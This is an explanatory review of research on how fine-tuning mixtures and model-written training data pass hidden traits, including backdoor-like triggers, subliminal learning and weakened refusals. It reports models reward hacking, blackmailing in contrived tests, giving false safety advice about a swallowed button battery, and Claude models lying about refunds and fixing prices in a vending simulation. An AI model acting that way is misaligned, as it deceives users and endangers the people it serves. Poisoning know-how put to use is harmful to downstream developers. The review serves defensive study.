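The experiments combine two kinds of data. The "poisoned" examples are connected with some trait, and all contain a trigger, such as the name Michael in the prompt. The old bird names count as poisoned too, although their content is harmless. The clean examples set the same kind of task without the trigger or the trait. In the bird-name version, "Michael:" comes before every request answered with an obsolete name, while "James:" or "Alice:" comes before requests answered with a name from the same book that is still in use.

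In another version, a copy of Qwen3-8B instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for prompts from Michael, and an ordinary copy wrote 100,000 lists for other prompts. None of the lists contains a German word, so any German in the answers of a model trained on them comes from subliminal learning, the passing of a trait through data that doesn't mention it. Clarke and colleagues also trained a small image classifier to label handwritten digits from 0 to 4 as "7" whenever a white patch appeared in one corner. They then tested whether the patch had the same effect on other digits.

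| Trait and model | Trigger, poisoned data only | Trigger, clean data added | No trigger, clean data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19th-century persona, Qwen3-8B | 8.1% | 71.9% | 6.1% or less |
| 19th-century persona, Gemma-3-4B | 8.3% or less | 77.3% | 6.1% or less |
| Answers in German, Qwen3-8B | 0% | 72.0% | 0% |
| Calling other digits "7", image classifier | 9.8% | 60.5% | 0.3% or less |

The bird-name rows also serve as a control for the original experiment. After training on the same task and the same book with both users' names, a single model answered Michael in a 19th-century manner and James normally. Apart from the users' names, only the age of the bird names differed systematically between the two sets of rows.

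Adding data also adds training steps, which could have caused the change. Clarke and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3-8B on the 5,000 poisoned number lists for as many steps as the largest mixture took, and the model gave no German answers. Even 100,000 poisoned lists without clean ones produced German answers at most 4.0% of the time. For the bird names, they gave Gemma the same total number of examples and steps but only 100 obsolete names, and the rate was 7.7%.

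The persona rates are probably too high, because the judge model was lenient. One of the researchers checked 220 answers from Gemma that the judge had marked as 19th-century and found a coherent persona in 55.5% of them. Many of the others contained only archaic fragments. In a subsample of 40, a stricter second rater accepted 27.5%, compared with 47.5% for the first rater. The contrast between Michael and the other names still holds, since the fragments also appeared only in answers to Michael.

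The persona appeared often only when the clean data closely resembled the poisoned data. In a set of 5,000 examples with 4% obsolete names, Qwen3-8B showed the persona in 39.8% of answers when the clean examples were other names from Audubon that are still in use. The rate was 60.1% when they were the modern names of the same birds, and 77.5% after the researchers corrected a few mistakes in that list. With general instructions as the clean data, it was at most 0.5%. If someone tries to repair such a dataset by adding each bird's modern name, but some feature of the prompts still distinguishes the old rows from the new ones, the additions could make the persona much stronger on prompts with that feature.

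### A regression with two features

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a ridge regression, which fits a set of examples while keeping the coefficients small. It has one feature for the task, such as naming a bird, and one for the trigger. The penalty on large coefficients represents fine-tuning's tendency to keep a model close to where it started. They assume the task feature is much stronger than the trigger feature, since a trigger such as a name is only a small part of an example.

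Suppose there are 100 poisoned examples, each with a task feature of 5, a trigger feature of 1 and a trait value $y$ of 1. The regression chooses two coefficients to minimize

$$\sum_i\,(y_i-u_i w_{\rm task}-v_i w_{\rm trig})^2+25\,(w_{\rm task}^2+w_{\rm trig}^2)$$

where $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the task and trigger features of example $i$. The two features always occur together, so the data can't determine which of them goes with the trait. Any coefficients with $5w_{\rm task}+w_{\rm trig}=1$ fit the examples perfectly, and the penalty settles the matter. Crediting the trait entirely to the task needs $w_{\rm task}=0.2$, for a penalty of 1. Crediting it entirely to the trigger needs $w_{\rm trig}=1$, for a penalty of 25. The best compromise credits 0.95 of the trait to the task and 0.04 to the trigger. An ordinary question from Michael contains the trigger but not the task, so the answer shows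 only 4% of the trait.

We then add 400 clean examples, each with a task feature of 5, no trigger and a trait value of 0. A regression that still credited the trait to the task would be wrong by 0.95 on each, so the best fit now credits 0.05 to the task and 0.76 to the trigger. When Michael asks the same question, the answer shows 76% of the trait, although none of the added examples contained his name or the trait.

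In general, with $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, the expected share of the trait that appears in response to the trigger is

$$L=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+q\,n_c)}$$

$a$ and $c$ are the penalties for crediting the task and the trigger (1 and 25 in the example above), and $q$ runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for a perfect match. Clarke and colleagues use $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$ as an illustration. With these values and 5,000 poisoned examples, $L$ is 3% without clean data and 69% with 10,000 perfectly matched clean examples. Adding more clean examples can't raise it above 77%. Unrelated data leaves it at 3%, which agrees with the finding that general instructions didn't bring out the 19th-century persona.

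The image classifier gives the most direct support for this explanation. When trained without clean versions of the digits 0 to 4, it classified 83.5% of these digits as "7" even when they had no patch. It had learned to associate the label with the kind of digit, as the regression would predict. Including clean versions in the training data removed this error, and the classifier learned to associate the label with the patch instead.

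The activations of the models trained on number lists also fit this explanation. Clarke and colleagues measured how far training had shifted them in the direction that an instruction to answer in German shifts them. After training on poisoned lists alone, the shift was small both for prompts that mentioned Michael (100 units) and for prompts that mentioned another name (51 units). After training on the mixture, the shift was 600 units for Michael, while the shift for other names was almost at right angles to the German direction.

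The regression also wrongly predicts that poisoned examples alone have almost no effect, however many there are. Gemma's rate of answering Michael in German peaked at 26% when it was trained on 50,000 poisoned lists and reached 100% with 200,000. The regression doesn't account for the optimizer either, which is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Gemma learned the German trait with AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight, but never with plain gradient descent. Clarke and colleagues reasonably treat the regression as a simplified hypothesis.

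### Reward hacking under a special prompt

Answering in German or like a Victorian is mostly harmless. Clarke and colleagues also tested a more serious case, reward hacking, using data in which an assistant games the way its work is scored. In one example, the user asks for a definition of "genetic algorithm" and promises a higher score for a higher proportion of technical terms. The assistant replies with a bare list of keywords.

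They paired these examples with an inoculation prompt that said the model's only goal was to pass the grading script. The clean examples were Qwen3-8B's own answers to other tasks from the same collection, under the ordinary prompt "You are a helpful assistant."

Before any fine-tuning, 4.3% of the model's answers to a set of 56 open-ended questions were misaligned under either prompt. After training on 970 reward-hacking examples, the rate under the special prompt was 6.7%. Replacing all but 194 of those examples with clean ones more than doubled that rate, to 15.7%, while the rate under the ordinary prompt was 4.5%. In one case, the model told a user whose four-year-old niece might have swallowed a button battery to wait, falsely claiming that such batteries are safe to swallow.

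Every run had the same number of training steps, so extra training can't explain the rise. Clarke and colleagues reported each run at the most misaligned of five checkpoints, which inflates the figures somewhat. A model they trained only on clean examples scored 5.4% by this method, up from 4.3% before training, so the inflation is small compared with the rise to 15.7%.

The behavior also appeared more often after training under a differently worded prompt that didn't mention grading, at 9.5% compared with 5.0% before. General instructions partly worked as clean data here, unlike with the bird names. The rate under the special prompt was 9.7% when Alpaca replaced the model's own answers, and 6.0% when school maths problems replaced them.

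It is too early to say how common this is. The reward-hacking result comes from one small model, with three runs for each mixture. Apart from the image classifier, all the experiments used models with 4 or 8 billion parameters and data that the researchers built for the purpose. The researchers also tested risky financial advice and didn't find the effect, because that data made the model misaligned on its own. Clean data then removed the misalignment from ordinary prompts but not from prompts with the trigger.

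### Reviewing the whole mix

Suppose an unusually careful developer reads two datasets, one with the obsolete bird names and one with the current ones, and trains a separate test model on each. Qwen3-8B would pass both tests, with a low rate of 19th-century answers each time, but training it on the two datasets together could still raise the rate to 71.9% for Michael. Approval of a dataset therefore holds only for the mix in which the developer tested it, so the developer needs to review the whole training mix, including the names, system prompts and formatting that distinguish its parts. Someone reading the answers is most likely to skip these details.

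One possible precaution is to remove such marks before combining data from different sources, as Clarke and colleagues suggest for templates and tags that identify which model wrote the data. They haven't tested it as a defense, but when they removed the names from all the number lists, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried. Differences in subject or writing style would be harder to remove.

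Developers usually assemble a chat model's training data from many sources, each meant to teach a particular behavior. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes how models learn unintended patterns from this data. For example, training on many corrections of false claims can make a model reject true claims too. Adding examples in which the assistant accepts true claims reduced the problem.

In that case contrasting data fixed the problem, possibly for the same reason that it did harm in the bird-name experiment. It helps the model connect a behavior with whatever distinguishes one group of examples from the other. That is useful if the distinguishing feature is whether a claim is true, and harmful if it is an irrelevant name. When the data mixes many sources, nobody can yet predict which features the model will connect with a behavior.

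It is also unclear whether a few odd examples would matter in a very large mix. With 500 poisoned number lists, Qwen3-8B's German answers peaked at 10% and 24% in two runs with 25,000 clean lists, but at 0% and 2% with 200,000. With 1,500 poisoned lists, the peak stayed between 42% and 62%, even with 400,000 clean ones. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 malicious documents could plant a simple backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, regardless of how much other data the models were trained on. Both results suggest that the number of odd examples can matter more than their share. But the 250 documents were a deliberate attack during the original training, so the backdoor result may not apply well to accidents in fine-tuning.

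Averages can hide some of these effects. When Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary chat, its overall misalignment under a coding prompt rose steadily with the share of insecure code. On some individual questions, however, misalignment peaked at an intermediate share and then fell, so testing only the lowest and highest shares would have missed the peaks.

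The most direct check is to leave out one source, train again and compare the results. *Chunky Post-Training* reports that removing one dataset made the model less likely to contradict users. Checking a hundred sources this way would take a hundred training runs. It would still miss any effect that either of two sources could cause alone, and the developer would have to know which behaviors to measure.

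## Model-written data that passes on its author's traits

Many sources of training data are now other models. A model can write thousands of worked answers in a day, and developers often use them to train a smaller or newer model. This is called distillation, and the model that writes the data is the teacher, while the one that learns from it is the student. A student can pick up more than the task, as when Clarke and colleagues' number lists led one to answer in German. Cloud, Le and colleagues discovered this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025, and *Nature* published their work in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

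### Traits in lists of numbers

In the best-known experiment, researchers give the teacher a system prompt saying that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. They then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers and filter out every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filter removed 23% to 38% of the answers in the original work, and that Cloud and colleagues trained each student on 10,000 of the rest. The student starts as a copy of the same model without the system prompt. After training, it often names the cat when asked for its favorite animal.

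The effect also occurs when the teacher has learned its preference through fine-tuning, and when it writes code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but in the open-weight Qwen2.5-7B only when the preferred animal was a cat, penguin, panda or phoenix.

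The effect can be large where it occurs. In Nief and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. With the best LoRA adapter size, this rose to 50.4% after training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves. Vo and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of the same model to name owls, then used them as teachers. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers, while the three teachers' students did so in 55.6% of theirs.

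To check that number lists in general don't cause this, researchers train other students on lists from an unmodified model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that, in small open models, such students lost as much general language ability as the others but didn't acquire the preference. Cloud and colleagues also shuffled the numbers across the teacher's answers, keeping the numbers but destroying their order. This sharply reduced the effect in GPT-4.1 nano, so the signal there seems to lie in whole sequences, not in a few telltale numbers.

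A reviewer would find no sign of the trait in such a list. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) recounts that Cloud and colleagues asked other models to judge the data and also placed it in a model's prompt, and that neither method identified the trait.

### Harmless answers from an unsafe teacher

A student can acquire harmful traits in much the same way as a fondness for owls. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) weakened a teacher's refusals by subtracting a "refusal direction" from its activations while it answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts. They trained one student on these answers and a control student on the normal teacher's answers to the same prompts, then gave both students 100 harmful requests. When this steering was strongest, the Qwen2.5-7B teacher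 complied with 92% of the requests and its student with 60%, compared with 6% for the control. For Llama-2-7B, the figures were 97%, 33% and 2%.

The prompts and training settings were the same for both students, so ordinary refusal erosion can't explain the gap. The Llama student complied with at most 5% of requests until its teacher's rate passed 45%, while the Qwen student's rate rose steadily with its teacher's. However, König and colleagues removed only broken answers, not those that showed signs of the trait. A teacher that can't refuse may also write more eager openings or fewer warnings, and the student could have imitated those. They also didn't test a random direction, so some of the effect might come from any disturbance to the teacher.

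A stricter filter doesn't necessarily help. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) describes student models trained on records of an agent's actions, after a keyword filter had removed destructive ones. The researchers then added a language model to audit the records. It caught all five destructive examples in a test but removed only one of the 1,200 training records. The transfer of destructive behavior averaged 35.5% before the audit and 41.8% after it. The increase is probably noise, since removing that one record moved one of the three students from 8.8% to 27.8%.

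### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. If the teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough step of training the student to imitate the teacher, on any data, can't make the student worse at what the teacher learned.

The argument is short. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights, and suppose the teacher takes one small gradient step on its own loss $L_T$, which might reward naming owls. Its weights move by $\Delta_T=-\varepsilon\nabla L_T(\theta_0)$. For some unrelated prompt, let $J$ be the matrix of how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's outputs on that prompt now differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$. A gradient step that shrinks the squared difference moves the student's weights by

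$$\Delta_S=\eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T$$

and changes the teacher's loss, as evaluated on the student, by about

$$\nabla L_T(\theta_0)\cdot\Delta_S=-\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2\le 0$$

A square can't be negative, so this loss falls or stays the same, whatever the prompt was about.

Suppose a teacher model and a student model each have only two weights, $a$ and $b$, which start at 0. A model's fondness for owls is $a$, and the number it writes is $a+b$. Training on owls raises the teacher's $a$ to 0.1, so its number also becomes 0.1. To match that number, a gradient step raises the student's $a$ and $b$ to 0.05 each, which gives the student half of the teacher's fondness for owls. A student with other starting weights might in effect compute its number as $b-a$. Matching the teacher's number would then raise $b$ and lower $a$, reducing that student's fondness for owls.

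The cleanest demonstration uses a small network that classifies handwritten digits and has some extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learns the digits through its ordinary outputs. The student starts from the same weights and learns only to copy the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. Although its training includes no digits or labels, the student then classifies digits well above chance. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, derived a version of the theorem for this network. Their derivation explains that more extra outputs help because the number of these outputs limits how much of the teacher's change can reach the student. It also explains that noise works better than real images because it exercises more of the network.

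The theorem assumes that the teacher and student each take a single tiny step, and that the student sees the teacher's exact outputs. Real students take hundreds of steps on sampled and filtered text. Li, Ying and colleagues show that a helpful term remains over many steps, but other terms appear and the guarantee no longer holds. Even under ideal conditions, the theorem gives only the direction of the change. The student's gain can be zero, and a developer can't use the theorem to predict whether a student will name owls in 1% or 60% of its answers.

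### What the student learns

Researchers first looked for the signal in particular tokens. Zur and colleagues proposed that some tokens are entangled, so making "owl" more likely also makes a number such as "087" more likely, and vice versa. Schrodi and colleagues then found that the effect persists without the entangled tokens, and traced it to divergence tokens, which are the tokens at the few positions where teacher models with different preferences would have written different numbers.

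Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain what the student learns from these tokens. They represent the teacher's system prompt as a steering vector, the average shift it causes in the model's activations $h$:

$$v_{\rm teacher}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[h(s_{\rm trait},x)-h(s_{\rm neutral},x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a request for numbers, and $s_{\rm trait}$ and $s_{\rm neutral}$ are system prompts with and without the preference. On their account, this vector changes how the model talks about animals and also accidentally affects which numbers it writes. Filtering the data removes mentions of animals but leaves the effects on the numbers. Training on those numbers shifts the student's activations in the same direction, because the shift helps it predict them, and the shift also gives the student the preference.

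They tested this by intervening on both teacher and student. When they removed the vector from a teacher that still had its system prompt, the student acquired almost none of the preference. When they added the vector to a model without the prompt, its student acquired the preference. Undoing the learned shift in a trained student removed over half of the trait-related behavior, so the vector accounts for much of the effect but not all of it. The vector also explains why students learn preferences for only some animals. Across 16 animals, students tended to learn the preferences whose vectors could steer the original model, and they never learned the four whose vectors couldn't steer it at all.

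Hadley and Gultepe disagree with Blank and colleagues about students of prompted teachers. In their experiments, the student of a teacher steered with a vector learned to imitate that vector. They found no such vector in the student of a teacher given a system prompt, although this student acquired the preference at least as strongly. The conflict may come partly from what each group measured. Hadley and Gultepe compared the student with a vector for the animal, computed from prompts like "Tell me about cats", while Blank and colleagues used the shift caused by the system prompt itself. A student could learn that shift without coming close to the animal's vector. But Hadley and Gultepe also failed to train a steering vector directly on the prompted teacher's data, which is harder to reconcile with the vector account.

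The two groups do agree that the link between animals and numbers is mostly an accident of the particular model. A link based on meaning would be one that a careful reader might spot, such as a cat-loving model writing more nines because cats have nine lives. Hadley and Gultepe tested for this by adding random noise to a model's weights and using the noisy copy as both teacher and student. Noise should have weakened a link based on meaning, but the change in preference became 1.9 times as large in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as large in Llama-3.1-8B.

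Researchers also disagree about which training methods allow the effect. Nief and colleagues found that it peaks at a medium adapter size and disappears when they update all the weights, and they call it an artifact of LoRA. Blank and colleagues also found it only with low-rank adapters, and only with adaptive optimizers like Adam. But Tang and colleagues produced it in Pythia-160M, a very small model, by updating all the weights with plain gradient descent at a high learning rate. These conditions therefore make the effect easier to obtain but aren't necessary. Results can conflict even for the same model family. Nief and colleagues saw no effect in Llama 3.1, while Hadley and Gultepe raised some of its preferences to nearly 100%.

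Even a strong effect may stay hidden if testing uses a different system prompt from training. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student under a system prompt that called it ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt and in 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt.

### Teachers from a different family

The theorem applies only when the teacher and student share an initialization, and Cloud and colleagues' attempts to pass traits between different models mostly failed. This suggested using a teacher from another model family as a simple precaution, but later results suggest this is less safe than it seemed. Tang and colleagues trained many Pythia students on number lists and counted how many named the teacher's favorite animal with a higher probability than every control student did.

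| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

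The teacher and student don't have to start from the same model for traits to transfer, but it helps a great deal in this setting. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the students' general language ability, so they may overstate how much would transfer in normal distillation.

Tang and colleagues also tested whether the order of the numbers matters. They replaced every number with a random draw, weighted by how often the teacher started a list with each number. The new lists produced 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. So in some models, part of the signal is in how often each number appears, which a reviewer could count. But the reviewer would need the unmodified model's frequencies for comparison, and couldn't tell from an excess of one number which trait goes with it.

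Ordinary text seems to carry traits between model families better than numbers do. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained two versions of Qwen3-32B on the same 22 scenarios, one to accept a risk of harm to people and the other to avoid it. Both then answered science and maths questions, and the researchers trained student models on the answers, keeping only questions that every version of the teacher had answered correctly. They then tested the students on scenarios in which an AI manager must choose between its business goal and people's safety. Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 31% of cases after training on the harm-accepting teacher's answers and 59% after training on the harm-avoiding teacher's. Granite-4.1-8B, an IBM model that does not share a starting point with the teacher, avoided harm in 28% and 52% of cases.

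Both sets of answers would pass a review for accuracy and decency. The two teachers would have chosen a different next token at only about 2% of positions, often in ordinary words like "how" or "rather". When Tang and Yen left those positions out of the training loss, the gap between the two Granite students shrank from 23.5 to 9.5 points, and the gap between the Qwen students shrank from 27.7 to 19.6. Leaving out the same number of random positions didn't shrink the gaps. The difference between teachers remained after another model rewrote the answers. Later preference training made students more careful but didn't close the gap.

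The effect varied across models. Teachers made from a Mistral model had a weaker influence, and Granite students barely differed by kind of teacher. Standard refusal tests also showed no consistent difference between students of the two kinds of teacher. The change in the students was closer to a shift in how they weighed goals against safety than to a general loss of safety training.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher only supplies probabilities or scores for each token, so the only text a reviewer could read is the student's. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misalignment transfers in this setting too. Tang and Yen found the same for harm avoidance, with a smaller gap of about 7 to 9 points.

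### Why filtering failed for Gemini

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has studied a similar problem in its Gemini models. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compares production models with versions that had only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The two behaved much alike on safety tests, so most of Gemini's safety properties seem to come from those two stages. The obvious way to remove a bad trait would be to drop the fine-tuning examples that display it.

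Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* reported in June 2026 that filtering fine-tuning data for safety properties often works badly. It examined three traits in Gemini: date confusion, where the model doubts that it is 2026 when summarizing documents from that year; blackmail, which the model can choose in a highly contrived test scenario; and negative emotion, measured by how much distress the model expresses when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong.

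For comparison, the team used Olmo 3, an open model that doesn't show these traits after its own fine-tuning. (For blackmail, this may only mean that Olmo is too weak to identify the opportunity.) The team took 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's fine-tuning data and trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on answers from different teachers. Flash still showed date confusion and blackmail when trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but largely didn't when trained on the original answers in Olmo's data, which two other models had written. Answers from the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 also supported the conclusion that the teacher matters. Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the prompts changed, and the choice of teacher made little difference.

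The team then looked for the prompts responsible. For date confusion, it picked out the 734 prompts where either set of answers mentioned a date. For blackmail, it picked out the 540 where either set involved role-play. Both traits followed the same pattern:

| Answers to the selected prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Trait after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Present |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | Absent |
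| None (prompts dropped) | Gemini's | Almost unchanged |

Dropping the prompts leaves the student with no example of how to handle a date, so it may generalize from the remaining Gemini answers. Replacing the answers gives it a different behavior to learn. A developer who wants to remove a trait may therefore do better to get new answers to the suspicious prompts than to delete those prompts.

The result is clearer for date confusion than for blackmail. Almost every change to the mix affected blackmail, including using Gemini's answers for just 89 prompts that one of the models had refused. Role-play may therefore be only one of several causes of blackmail.

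The team started with seven hypotheses about why filtering fails, and its experiments bear on them unequally.

| Hypothesis | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Mild examples get past the filter, and the student generalizes from them | Fits the trait's return after dropping prompts, but the team couldn't identify the examples |
| Subliminal learning | The traits passed between models with different starting weights, which the team counts against it |
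| Some data evokes a Gemini persona that the model learned in pretraining | The three traits behaved differently, which makes a single persona unlikely |
| The student infers a persona from the answers as a whole | Fits the trait's return, and the smooth rise in date confusion as the team mixed in more Gemini answers |
| The prompts don't cover the tested behavior, so the model falls back on pretraining | Possible for negative emotion, but Gemini's prompts weren't needed for the other two traits |
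| Certain prompts cause the trait, whoever answers them | The same |
| Pretraining fixes the trait, whatever the fine-tuning | Olmo's answers removed date confusion and blackmail, though pretraining may contribute to negative emotion |

Tang and colleagues have shown that subliminal learning doesn't require shared starting weights, so the case against it is weaker than the team suggests. A better reason for doubt is that some of Gemini's answers were related to the traits. These included discussions of dates and role-play, so ordinary imitation could explain much of the transfer. The experiments don't separate the effect of mild examples of the traits from that of an inferred persona, and both may contribute.

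### Authorship as a risk factor

Two datasets with the same questions and equally correct answers can have different effects because different models wrote them. A reviewer may not be able to tell from the text which model wrote it, so they need a record of the model that wrote each part, its system prompt and its earlier fine-tuning. It also helps to test the models that wrote the data. If one of them blackmails people in a test scenario, that is a reason to be careful about training on its maths answers.

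Such a test can reveal a risk, but it can't measure how strongly a student will show the trait. Gemini 3 Flash blackmailed more often than its teachers but showed less date confusion. Tang and colleagues compared teachers trained on different sets of documents to favor bears. Some preferred bears about equally but passed on very different amounts of that preference, depending on where in the documents the statements about bears had appeared.

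Training data can also pass on a bias that its author doesn't have. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues that scores existing preference data by how well each example agrees with a model under a biased system prompt, then keeps the examples that agree best. Training on this selection can produce the bias, so a model that only selects data may influence a student much as a model that writes it does.

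### A model trained on its own outputs

Developers also train models on data generated by the same model or a close relative. Number lists transmit traits most strongly when the teacher and student share most or all of their weights, as they do here. A model's own outputs could therefore probably preserve its unwanted traits even after a filter has removed every visible sign of them. This is an inference from the laboratory results, and none of the experiments above tests it directly in a production model.

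The inference needs a qualification, because a model that trains on all of its own answers has nothing to learn from them. If it samples answers $y$ from its own distribution $\pi_\theta$, the average gradient is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=0$$

A model trained on its own unaltered outputs keeps roughly the same traits. In practice, developers usually change something. They may add a system prompt while the model writes and remove it for training, keep only the best answers, or use a finished chat model's answers to train a new version from the same pretrained model. In each case the teacher's distribution differs from the student's, and the student can learn from the difference. The last case is closest to the laboratory setup.

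Training on model-written data needn't make a trait stronger with each generation. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism, and trained each generation on the previous one's answers. With supervised fine-tuning, the traits mostly persisted or faded. When the models wrote free-form documents instead, traits grew in only 12 of 270 runs. Traits grew reliably only under preference training that favored the latest model's answers and continued from the same weights each time. Roe and colleagues didn't hide the traits in the data, so their results don't show whether a trait can get past a filter.

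Vo and colleagues, who did use a filter, passed the owl preference through ten generations of number lists, starting each student from the same original model. The share of answers that mentioned owls fell from 55.6% in the first generation to 21.1% in the tenth. Without the default system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, although its activations were still shifted toward the teachers'. A developer who tested only without that prompt would have concluded that the preference was gone.

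Some evidence also points against a special risk from a model's own outputs. When Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's probabilities instead of its text, teachers from the student's own base model did not consistently pass on more of their preference than other teachers did. In 13 of 30 pairings, a teacher from a different model passed on more than one from the student's own base.

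A direct test would train copies of one model on the same prompts, with answers from three teachers: a related model that has the trait, a version of that model without it, and an unrelated model that shows the trait equally often. The answers would have to pass the same filter and match in length and accuracy. If the student picked up more of the trait from the related model with the trait than from the unrelated one, and none from the version without it, the relationship itself would be a risk. If both teachers with the trait had the same effect, developers would have reason to worry about a teacher's behavior whether or not it is related to the student.

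## Business-skills training and dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7

Google DeepMind traced two of Gemini's unwanted traits to the model that wrote its training answers. Anthropic found a similar problem in training meant to teach Claude Opus 4.7 a useful skill. It had trained the model in business skills and in robustness against adversarial agents, such as a supplier's AI that tries to cheat it. According to the *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Opus 4.8, a report on the model's abilities and safety released with it on May 28, this training "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty." Anthropic left the training out of Opus 4.8.

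### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic's two-paragraph account mentions "training environments", which usually means simulated tasks that score a model's actions for reinforcement learning. If Anthropic used these, there were no fixed target answers to review. A reviewer could have read the tasks and scoring rules beforehand, but the model's attempts would have existed only once training began. For example, a negotiation task might reward a low purchase price without mentioning lies, and the model might discover that inventing a rival offer gets a better price. Anthropic doesn't describe the mechanism, so this is a guess.

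Ye and colleagues cite the case as a "business skill dataset" that looked like ordinary training data and turned out, after deployment, to increase dishonesty. Anthropic doesn't confirm those details in its account. It doesn't describe the data or give its size, and it doesn't say whether it found the problem before or after releasing Opus 4.7, which came out about six weeks before Opus 4.8. It also doesn't say whether anyone reviewed the training beforehand, or what they expected it to do. The case is good evidence that training with an ordinary purpose can have a bad side effect, but weak evidence about benign-looking data, because outsiders can't rule out that the material was full of bluffing that a reader would have noticed.

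### Less deception and less profit

Anthropic mentions the training to explain the model's results on Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by the company Andon Labs. A model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. It has to find suppliers, negotiate with them by email, manage stock and set prices. Its score is the money it has at the end. According to Epoch AI's description of the test (*Vending-Bench 2*), some suppliers are adversarial, and Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000.

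Earlier Claude models had cheated in this simulation. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, a more capable Claude model, formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, and Andon Labs found none of the other behaviors. But it also made much less money:

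| Final balance | Maximum reasoning effort | High reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | $7,971 |
| Opus 4.8 | $2,992 | $5,787 |

The figures for maximum effort probably exaggerate the loss of business skill. At that setting, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as it did at high effort, so it had to condense its record of earlier events more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects it forgot more as a result. Comparing Opus 4.8 at high effort with Opus 4.7 at maximum effort largely removes this problem, because they used about the same amount of reasoning. Opus 4.8 still finished with 47% less money in that comparison. With both models at high effort, it finished with 27% less.

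Some of Opus 4.8's mistakes are what one would expect from a model that had lost this training. It sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including over $9,000 in one run for a "membership", and it paid suppliers about twice the price that Opus 4.7 negotiated. Other mistakes are harder to connect with the removal of the training. For example, Opus 4.8 rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run, which looks more like poor planning or memory than naivety about business.

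### How strong the attribution is

Anthropic could have tested the link by training two versions of the model, with and without the business component. It says it investigates how different training environments affect alignment, but doesn't say whether it made this comparison. The word "contributed" also allows for other causes. Without the details, outsiders must rely mostly on comparing two released models, which differ in more than this component.

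Opus 4.8 is also more honest in areas far from business. Anthropic reports in its release announcement that the model is about four times less likely than Opus 4.7 to leave flaws in its own code unmentioned, but doesn't mention the business training. If removing that training caused the improvement, then the training had made Opus 4.7 less honest well outside business. But Anthropic also trains its models to be honest, and changes to that training could explain the improvement just as well.

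Opus 4.6 also cheated, which is another reason for caution. Either it had received similar training, or something else can produce the same behavior. Andon Labs also noticed that when Opus 4.8 declined to cheat, it usually seemed to do so to avoid being caught or punished, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had more often given ethical reasons. Removing the component evidently didn't fully restore the earlier models' conduct.

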